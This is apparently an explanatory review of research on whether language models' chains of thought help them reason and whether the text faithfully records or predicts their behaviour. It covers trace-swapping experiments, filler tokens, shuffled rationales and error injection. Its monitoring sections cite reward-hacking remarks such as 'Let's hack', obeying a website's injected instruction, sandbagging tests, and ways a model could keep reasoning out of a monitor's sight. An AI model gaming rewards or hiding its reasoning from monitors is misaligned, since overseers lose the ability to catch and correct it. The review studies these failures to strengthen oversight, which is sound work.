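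The models that learned from correct traces also wrote some invalid ones. Among the Wilson mazes that the Wilson model solved, 97.7% of the traces were valid. Correct solutions therefore usually came with valid traces, although Valmeekam and colleagues stress that the figure falls short of 100%. This was less often true on harder problems. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the model solved 67.8% of new problems within the range of difficulty it had trained on, and 87.9% of those solutions followed a valid trace. On the hardest problems, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of those solutions followed a valid trace. The Wilson model also sometimes completed a search without breaking any rules but then gave a different route from the one it had found. This happened in about 8% of its responses across the five maze types.

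Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the solution could further weaken the link between valid traces and correct solutions. It raised the correct-trace model's accuracy on random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped-trace model's accuracy rose to 98.5%, though it still wrote no valid traces. Trace length was not a reliable guide to the work required either. For the Wilson model, it increased with difficulty on familiar mazes but had almost no relation to difficulty on random-wall mazes.

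A swapped trace has no statistical connection to the maze it accompanies, so a model that imitates such traces well writes a chain that carries no information about the maze. Information about the maze therefore can't reach the solution by the mediated route. It must take the direct route, through attention to the maze itself and to the internal values computed along the way. The trace might still help by giving the network thousands of extra positions at which to compute, or learning to predict search steps may have taught the model something general about mazes. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it rules out the idea that traces help only when they describe a search of the maze they accompany.

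More surprisingly, accuracy dipped when a quarter, a half or three quarters of the training traces were swapped, but recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than whether the traces are correct.

### The same test on school mathematics

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that includes Kambhampati, qualifies this conclusion. The team trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems in which one quantity depends on others. A problem might give the number of organs in a manatee and the number of manatees in a salt marsh, and ask for the number of organs in the marsh. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the team then tested the models on longer ones.

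They also tried a milder form of damage than swapping. They scrambled together all the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace and left the remaining sentences intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

| Trace in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
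| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Here the swapped traces did slightly worse than no trace. The model that used them reached 82% on familiar problems, against 88% for the model without traces. Most of both figures comes from the short problems in the mix, which a single pass can often solve. On long problems, the swapped traces left the model close to guessing. So the large advantage they gave in the mazes doesn't carry over to every task. One possible reason is that a maze solution is itself a long sequence of tokens, so a model can still work step by step while it writes the route, whereas the answer to the word problem is a single number.

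The scrambled traces did much better. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, no trace passed the checker, but the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces. A scrambled block still contains the problem's names and values, which later sentences can use. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that traces' problem-specific content matters for generalization, even though a useful trace need not be a correct derivation token for token.

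Even the model that learned only from correct traces didn't always write valid ones. An invalid trace came with 0.5% of its correct answers on 15-operation problems and 31.6% on 23-operation problems. About half of the invalid traces on the 23-operation problems had no errors in form or arithmetic. Most of these used the wrong quantities at some step, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem.

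### Dots that replace a chain of thought

Filler tokens allow a cleaner test because they are the same for every question and so carry no information about any of them. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues found no benefit from a row of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reviews tests in which filler helped neither Claude 2 nor GPT-3.5, then shows that a transformer can learn to use dots, but only with special training.

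The task was to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero when only the last digit counts. For example, the items (7, 5), (2, 2) and (1, 3) sum to (10, 10), which counts as (0, 0). A network can use a separate dot to add each pair of items, then look in the next layer for a third item that brings the sum to zero. A small model of 34 million parameters solved the task perfectly with dots but did poorly on longer lists without them. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written chains of reasoning that broke the task into independent sums. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use them.

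This matches the theory of blank tokens. Each dot gives the network another position for a calculation, and because all the dots are known in advance, the network can process them at the same time. But a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer, as a written token can. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) write that blank tokens make the computation wider, while a written chain makes it deeper.

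Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if the number of blank tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input length. Earlier work had shown that they can solve nothing outside TC⁰. To show that they can solve everything in it, Merrill and Sabharwal use the fact that any problem in TC⁰ can be written as a logical formula with a fixed number of variables, each standing for a position in the input. The transformer assigns one blank token to every combination of the variables' values and evaluates the formula layer by layer. For an input of 100 tokens and a formula with three variables, that takes $100^3$, or a million, blank tokens.

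So if the five-object problem lies outside TC⁰, no number of dots would let a fixed network solve it for arbitrarily many swaps. Like the earlier constructions, the theorem relies on idealized attention and shows only that suitable weights exist. London and Kanade add some evidence from training. Their two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a string contains an even number of ones when they had blank tokens, but apparently couldn't learn it without them.

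### Filler in large models

Recent large models benefit from filler without being specially trained to use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when filler, such as counting up from one, came before the answer.

The gain was larger for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests in which each question came with filler, the numbers from 1 up to some limit, and the model was told to answer immediately. It produced no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 samples. The table shows its accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points, adjusted for guessing, with different amounts of filler.

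| Task | No filler | 10 numbers | 100 numbers | 500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Hash, a serial reasoning task | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Lookups through several links | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions about false beliefs (Sally-Anne) | 99.0% | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
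| Strategic scheming, numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 |

On competition mathematics, 500 filler numbers eliminated more than half of the errors (95% confidence interval for the gain: 10.0 to 14.6 points). Doubling the filler to 1,000 numbers didn't help further. Two of the tasks with no gain were already at or near 100%, so they are weak tests of whether filler can help. The losses on the scheming task are harder to explain. With ten numbers, the drop was clearly larger than chance would produce, but with 500 it was not.

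Most of the improvement must have come from the longer filler, not from the extra sentence that came with it in the model's instructions. The test with ten numbers included that sentence too and gained only 2.1 points.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside models given filler tokens. They asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights, questions that required an intermediate value, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

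The model's internal activations at the dots contained the intermediate values. In the addition task, the two numbers appeared at different dots, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues ran pairs of questions such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93", in which the number to add was the same but the fact differed. They copied the cached values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidate tokens in the second run, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Identical dots can therefore affect the answer differently, depending on the values cached at them.

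On the equations, the values at the dots appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered in a single pass, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote its steps in words, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The distinction between parallel and serial computation predicts roughly this pattern.

Extra computation doesn't explain every gain from filler, however. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi and lists of animals. On four-digit multiplication, the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most without worked examples helped it most with five or ten. In one test without examples, the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. Accuracy still improved, even though those positions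 couldn't have computed anything about the question. In such cases, filler seems to act more like a change of wording in a prompt.

Filler can also do harm this way. Lists of words made another Qwen model stop using the short answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication dropped from about 90% to near zero. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions from characters such as spaces, tabs and full stops, but larger amounts of a special padding token badly hurt the performance of most of the models.

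These results support the prompt view by clearly showing that text with no relevant meaning can raise the chance of a correct answer. They also fit the idea that the best addition depends on the model, since different models work best with different filler. But the evidence is weaker for additions that a model learns to write, which are what the prompt view is about. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to let Qwen3-235B choose its own filler. The model learned to use some fillers much more than others, but the filler gave no lasting benefit at test time.

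Reasoning tokens that nobody can read may still carry information. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that learns to reason with abstract tokens, which are not words in any language. According to the paper, a few such token positions can learn to store or carry information. A chain of these tokens would mean nothing to a person, as the prompt view allows, but it could also store intermediate results. The two views, that the tokens act as a prompt and that they store results, conflict only if the tokens help without carrying any information about the problem.

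### Shuffling the words of a rationale

If the wording of a chain of thought didn't matter, replacing it with other text or scrambling it wouldn't make the answers worse. Wang and Wei (2026) tested this on recent Qwen and Gemma models in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* One model wrote a rationale, which is a chain of thought for a question. The researchers then altered the rationale and put it into the context of the answering model, which in some tests was the model that had written it. They repeated this with eight combinations of models.

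In one combination, the answering model scored 49.9% without a rationale and 84.2% with the full rationale on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Putting the sentences in random order hardly changed the score. Shuffling all the words lowered it much more, but over half of the gain remained. Wang and Wei then cut the rationale into blocks of three words and shuffled the blocks, keeping the order within each one.

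| Text before the answer | MMLU-Pro | Hard mathematics (MATH-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Blocks of five words shuffled | 81.3% | 65.7% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Full rationale | 84.2% | 72.3% |

They measure how much short-range order restores with

$$GR(n) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(n) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{sentences shuffled}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}$$

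where $\mathrm{Acc}(n)$ is the accuracy with blocks of $n$ words. For three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro, this is $(78.3 - 69.6)/(83.5 - 69.6) \approx 0.63$, so they recover nearly two thirds of the gap. In mathematics, some combinations of models needed five-word blocks to recover half of it, perhaps because the model has to see which numbers and operations belong together.

Wang and Wei also checked simpler explanations. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference on the multiple-choice tests. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit.

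The Wikipedia result is a problem for the strong version of the prompt view, which holds that any suitable text would help, regardless of its content. If extra positions or a general cue to the topic were enough, the passages should have helped about as much as the shuffled rationales. The model needs words that were worked out for the specific question.

But the results are also evidence against the idea that the answering model follows the chain as an argument, from premises to conclusion. If it did, shuffling the sentences should have hurt its answers far more.

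The view that tokens store results fits the evidence from shuffling better, because shuffling removes the order of the results but leaves them in the text. In the wire problem, "48", "inches" and "8" would all remain. Keeping a few words together would also preserve the link between "48" and "inches". On this view, the model relies more on the results in the rationale than on the order of its steps.

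In this experiment, a model wrote the rationale in the normal order, so each step could use the ones before it, and the rationale was shuffled only afterwards. The results therefore show that a model can read a finished chain out of order, but they don't show that a model could have produced the same results by writing nonsense.

### What small models can show about large ones

The maze and word-problem experiments use small models trained only on the researchers' data. Levy and colleagues suggest that a large model's training on human text may make it more likely to use words with their ordinary meaning. The experimenters also chose to make the swapped traces independent of the problems. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts doesn't impose this independence. If chains with useful results lead to correct answers more often, training will make such chains more likely, even though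 it never checks their content.

Valmeekam and colleagues reply that small models let researchers check whether a trace is valid. DeepSeek's R1 may write many pages in ordinary language, and researchers have neither its full training data nor a program that can tell whether each sentence is a valid step. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiments on word problems, correct answers did not reliably come with valid traces, even though the training traces were all correct and nothing gave the model a reason to hide its reasoning. They therefore think it would be unwise to assume that this doesn't happen in larger models, but they also say that extrapolating directly from their results to the most capable models is unwarranted.

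Some evidence does come from models with ordinary pretraining. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which members of their group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on questions that break down into checkable parts. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps with correct answers did better than models trained on correct steps. They also cite a study in which a smaller model still improved at mathematics and programming after training on traces with largely incorrect calculations. But wrong steps can still contain relevant facts and a useful format, so this is weaker evidence than a swapped trace would provide.

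Valmeekam and colleagues also tested swapped traces on a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search steps written in English. They consider the results largely consistent with those of the small models, noting that swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But fine-tuning on solutions alone raised it to 99.7%. On depth-first mazes, the model scored 78.2% when trained on solutions alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct traces. After training on correct traces, every correct solution it gave for these mazes came with a valid trace. On drunkard's-walk mazes, it scored 61.5% with solutions alone, 38.1% with swapped traces and 53.4% with correct traces.

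So the pretrained model gained little or nothing from the irrelevant traces, but it gained a great deal from the relevant ones on one unfamiliar type of maze. Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before, as Valmeekam and colleagues note, which would explain why solutions alone were enough on most of the loop-free mazes. Even so, this is the closest test of whether their main result extends to pretrained models, and it supports the objection more than the reply.

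## The dispute over whether the text is a usable record

A chain of thought with some errors or steps out of order may still be worth reading for some purposes. A company that runs thousands of AI agents may want a warning when one is about to cheat, and a doctor may want to know why a model suggests a diagnosis. Two position papers from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how far the text can serve such purposes, although Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, co-wrote both.

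### The case for monitoring the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that developers can block an action or investigate it. The researchers, who come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, accept that the text is an incomplete record but give two reasons to expect it to be informative.

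The first is that models need to think out loud on hard tasks. By the argument from serial depth, any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain. This guarantees that the tokens contain information the model uses, but not that a person can understand it. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on pretraining, which gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. (This is not the earlier sense of necessity, in which changing the chain changes the answer.)

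The argument fails for harms that take little reasoning. A model probably needs to plan in order to copy its own weights to another computer unnoticed, but an agent that people trust with important work might do damage with a single command. Even on a hard task, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. A model could work out a complicated program in the text and decide within a single forward pass to put a flaw in it. The argument also weakens if models learn to do more in each pass, if new architectures feed results back into the model without tokens, or if training makes the text drift from readable English.

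The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have found chains containing remarks such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear in how many of these cases the model needed to write out its reasoning and in how many it only tended to. A tendency is easier to lose than a need, since a model might stop writing such remarks if training penalised long chains or rewarded harmless-looking ones, or if it learned that someone was reading them. So when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

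### The case against calling it an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a revised version of their 2025 paper, apply a stricter standard. To count as an explanation, the text has to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer, though it can leave out minor operations. Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out a hypotenuse of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. They set four criteria:

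- *Causal relevance*: each step makes a difference. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer results from the stated reasoning. This fails if the prompt contains the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the source.
- *Completeness*: the text discloses every critical cause, which is also how Zaman and Srivastava use the word.
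- *Soundness*: the steps meet the proper standards, such as those of logic. A chain that gives the hypotenuse as 16 and later uses 13 without comment does not.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three criteria, and Barez and colleagues' argument works without it. If a model really does multiply 4 by 6 in the wire problem, an accurate account of its reasoning has to include the mistake. They acknowledge this and say faithfulness does not strictly require soundness, yet they also call the four criteria jointly necessary.

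Barez and colleagues expect a chain of thought to be an incomplete record of a model's computation because a network computes many things in parallel, while a text presents one step after another. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the multiplication table and calculate it, all in the same pass. A chain that describes long division covers one of these routes at most, and deleting a step may not change the answer because another route still leads to 8. They note that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

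They also cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found some features inside the network that looked up the approximate sum and others that calculated, but when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual method of carrying digits. The model gave this description after answering, so the finding is weaker evidence about tokens written before the answer.

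Barez and colleagues defend the standard against the objection that it is too strict because people also give inaccurate reasons for their decisions. They reply that others can check what people say about important decisions against evidence such as documents, whereas users often take a chain at face value. Training can also teach a model to keep its objectives out of the text. And researchers can inspect a model's activations without the legal and moral objections that inspecting a person's thoughts would raise.

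### How often researchers treat the text as an explanation

To find out how common this is, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort them by their claims about interpretability. The categories changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the survey.

| Field | Treat the text as an explanation (2025 version) | Main claims depend on it (2026 version) |
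|---|---|---|
| All papers | 244 of 1,000 (24%) | 217 of 1,000 (22%) |
| Medicine | 16 of 42 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Autonomous vehicles (2025) or robots (2026) | 17 of 27 (63%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Law (2025) or law and finance (2026) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The 2025 figures count papers that present chain of thought as interpretable and also build a system or dataset on it. The prompt for this version began by telling GPT-4o that chains of thought are not interpretable, which may have influenced how it classified the papers. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83.

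The 2026 version counts only papers whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the chain did not reflect the model's computation. Another 15% showed chains to readers as explanations without relying on them in this way. If medicine and robotics had matched the overall rate, each would have had about eight such papers instead of 14. Law and finance would have had about three, as the survey found, so there is no sign that the practice is more common there. The drop from 63% to 38% for autonomous systems also shows how much the result depends on the categories.

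### What a monitor can predict from the text

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor, itself a language model, could predict facts about a model's behaviour. The researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. The monitor was given only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of these.

Some evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can find evidence in the chain of thought for why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor predicts something the researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

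The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property. TNR, the true negative rate, is how often it doesn't flag a case that lacks the property. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and flagging by coin toss scores 0.25. Accuracy would be misleading because if only 1% of runs involved cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

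Evaluations that change the prompt need to adjust for answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 40% of runs without a hint and 60% with it. The hint accounts for only 20 of those 60 percentage points, or a third of the answers, and the score takes this share into account.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. The main exception was Scruples, where monitorability was very low. Scruples tests whether reasoning about pleasing the user appears in the text.

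Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often come close to a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". One likely reason the larger model is harder to monitor is that a larger network can do more of its reasoning within each pass.

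Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", also helped the monitor. The monitor gained more from the chain of thought the model wrote before replying than from the reply. These results are from 2025, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra.

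Random variation affected some of the original scores. The researchers ran each problem 30 times with the changed prompt and 30 times without it, so a hint with no effect could appear to have one by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 60% of the runs to select problems with a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. In a test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability had seemed to fall late in training under the old method. Under the new method, too few problems still had a real effect at that stage to support any score.

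### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

Text can help to predict a model's behaviour without describing the computation behind it. Similarly, small white spots inside the cheeks let a doctor predict a measles rash a few days before it appears, although the spots don't cause the rash or show how the virus spreads through the body. Suppose a model writes "Let's hack" in 80% of the runs in which it cheats and in 2% of the others. A monitor that looked only for this phrase would score 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.78, whether or not writing the phrase contributed to the cheating.

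Guan and colleagues aim for monitorability instead of faithfulness because they consider faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. They give the example of a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. The chain leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the chain.

Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in aims. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safeguards, to catch some of the misbehaviour those would miss. Barez and colleagues worry about people who trust a convincing rationale. For example, an engineer who reads "no obstacles ahead" in a self-driving car's chain might look for the fault in the wrong place if the vision system had detected a cyclist but classified it as a static sign. In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues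 accept that an unfaithful chain can help a monitor if it reveals some information about bad intentions. This is hard to reconcile with their survey, which counts papers that use chains for oversight or to detect deception as making claims that require faithful text.

Faithfulness can still matter for prediction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways for monitoring to fail: the chain lacks the information, the monitor can't understand it, or the monitor understands it but draws the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example of the first. When a prompt included a patient's own diagnosis, the model's chain often raised the possibility that it was a trap and did not visibly cite it as evidence. The monitor reasonably concluded that the model had not used it, yet over many runs the model was more likely to choose that diagnosis. In another health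 evaluation, the monitor mistook an answer the model had only considered for the one it chose, although the score there was still 96%.

Knowing why a sign predicts something also helps to tell when it will stop doing so. Training could stop a model from writing "Let's hack" without stopping it from cheating, just as a drug can bring down a fever without curing the infection. There is some protection against this if the model needs to think out loud, because it would do worse at the task without the text, but none if it only tends to think out loud.

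### Whether people can tell which steps mattered

Even if the chain contains the right information, people may misread how its sentences depend on one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, always choosing the most probable token. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of it.

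Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. They had to pick which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a given later sentence, and they could see how the changed sentence would begin. On average they got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a background in science or technology nor more time per question made a significant difference. For half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 21%, worse than guessing, on Qwen3's.

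However, the test covers only how deleting one sentence changes a later one, which is narrower than the reasons for an answer. In one example, the problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates these numbers, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The model can still read the distance in the problem if the restated numbers are deleted. Deleting the remark about breaking it down makes the model start to write "So first, maybe I should find", which changes what comes next but perhaps not how it solves the problem. Deleting one sentence at a time therefore misses the influence of any fact that also appears elsewhere in the context. The study shows that people are bad at predicting the effects of such deletions, but leaves open whether they could identify the calculations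 that an answer depends on.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a different measure of how much each step matters. It reports that the text alone indicates the important steps reasonably well in incorrect responses, but hardly at all in correct ones. If this holds more widely, the text is more useful for diagnosing wrong answers than for explaining correct ones.

### Questions that divide the views

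Suppose someone changes "48 inches" to "60 inches" in the chain for the wire problem. If the model relies on the chain for stored results, it should tend to answer 10. If the chain works as a prompt regardless of its content, the change should affect the answer no more than a rewording that keeps the meaning. If the model had already settled on its answer and wrote the chain to justify it, it should still answer 8.

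Both sides care how often the text leaves out something that influenced the answer, but they can tolerate different amounts of omission. A monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases, whereas Barez and colleagues do not count a chain as an explanation if it omits one critical cause. The argument that models need to think out loud depends on how hard a task they can do without reasoning tokens, since on easier tasks any reasoning they write is optional. It also depends on whether models keep using words with their ordinary meaning when training rewards only the final answer.

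## Whether changing the reasoning changes the answer

Researchers have been running versions of the "60 inches" experiment since at least 2023. These tests are easier to run than to interpret. If editing the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the reasoning, corrected it, or solved the problem again from the question.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered, in several ways, the chains of reasoning that a 175-billion-parameter model had written for eight multiple-choice tests. The chains averaged four sentences. To find out how early the answer was settled, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. They also had another model introduce a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from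 there.

In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where they cut or altered the chain.

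| Test | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

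The model depended heavily on its chain of thought for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. The degree of dependence did not correspond to the gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain of thought changed many answers but barely affected the score, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the exact wording carried hidden information by having a model reword the opening sentences of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all the tests, which suggests that the meaning of those sentences mattered more than their phrasing. Replacing the whole chain with dots gave no benefit, although some newer models do gain from filler.

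Reliance on the chain also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tests, the chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, models relied on the chain less when they were larger and when the sums were easier. Both patterns would make sense if a model depends on its chain mainly when it can't easily solve the problem without one.

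### An injected error on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea on a much larger scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered the step that fell a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Their main model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, produced 21,238 continuations.

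Suppose a chain of reasoning has someone with 5 apples buy 3 more, for a total of 8, and the edit changes the 3 to 7 and the 8 to 12. The model might continue with 8 as if nothing had changed, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It might point out that the number in the problem is 3 and correct the total, which they call self-correction. Or it might answer 12, which is error propagation. In a real example from Gemma, the altered step was that A is left of B and B is left of C, so A must be to the *right* of C. Gemma then gave the order as C, A, B, which fits the false conclusion but contradicts the premise that B is left of C, and its answer was wrong.

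The researchers ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B and on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before any edit | Error reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| | BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% |
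| | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| | BBH | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| | BBH | 20.2% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, injected errors reached the final answer more often on the tests where the model was less accurate. The same was true within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. The share of errors that reached Gemma's final answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, one of its best subjects, to 53.7% in "global facts".

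The comparison between tests is flawed because the GSM8K edits changed numbers or operations, while the other edits inserted false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also inserted false statements on GSM8K and changed numbers on BBH's multi-step arithmetic problems.

| Edit | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic in BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operation changed | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement inserted | 6.5% | 18.6% |

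The figures of 6.5% and 64.5% come from different tasks and different kinds of edit, so the fair comparisons are within each row, where the kind of edit is the same. In both rows, errors got through more often on the harder task, by 61 percentage points for changed numbers and 12 for false statements.

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of edit. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation. But on multi-step arithmetic, the kind of edit made a difference of 46 points, so it does matter when the edit changes the calculation itself. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, since adding one to a number did about as much harm as doubling it and adding three.

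The BBH figures are probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample of continuations and found that the error had caused the wrong answer in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the published labels for the same sample. The automatic scoring had often marked correct answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. The tests still ranked in the same order, with MMLU at 15% and GSM8K at 0%.

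The DeepSeek model doesn't fit the pattern well. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that taught it to check its own work. However, they altered steps in the solution, which the model writes after it finishes thinking. If the original thinking was still in the context, the model could have found the correct result there, so these figures may be weak evidence of how far it depends on its reasoning tokens.

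### Ignoring an error or correcting it

When the final answer was right despite the edit, a language model judged whether Gemma had ignored the error (bypass) or corrected it (self-correction). In one case, the altered step gave the value of "not(True)" as True. Gemma then used the correct value, False, without mentioning the mistake. The judge's instructions were to count silent use of the correct value as self-correction, but the two human annotators counted it as bypass.

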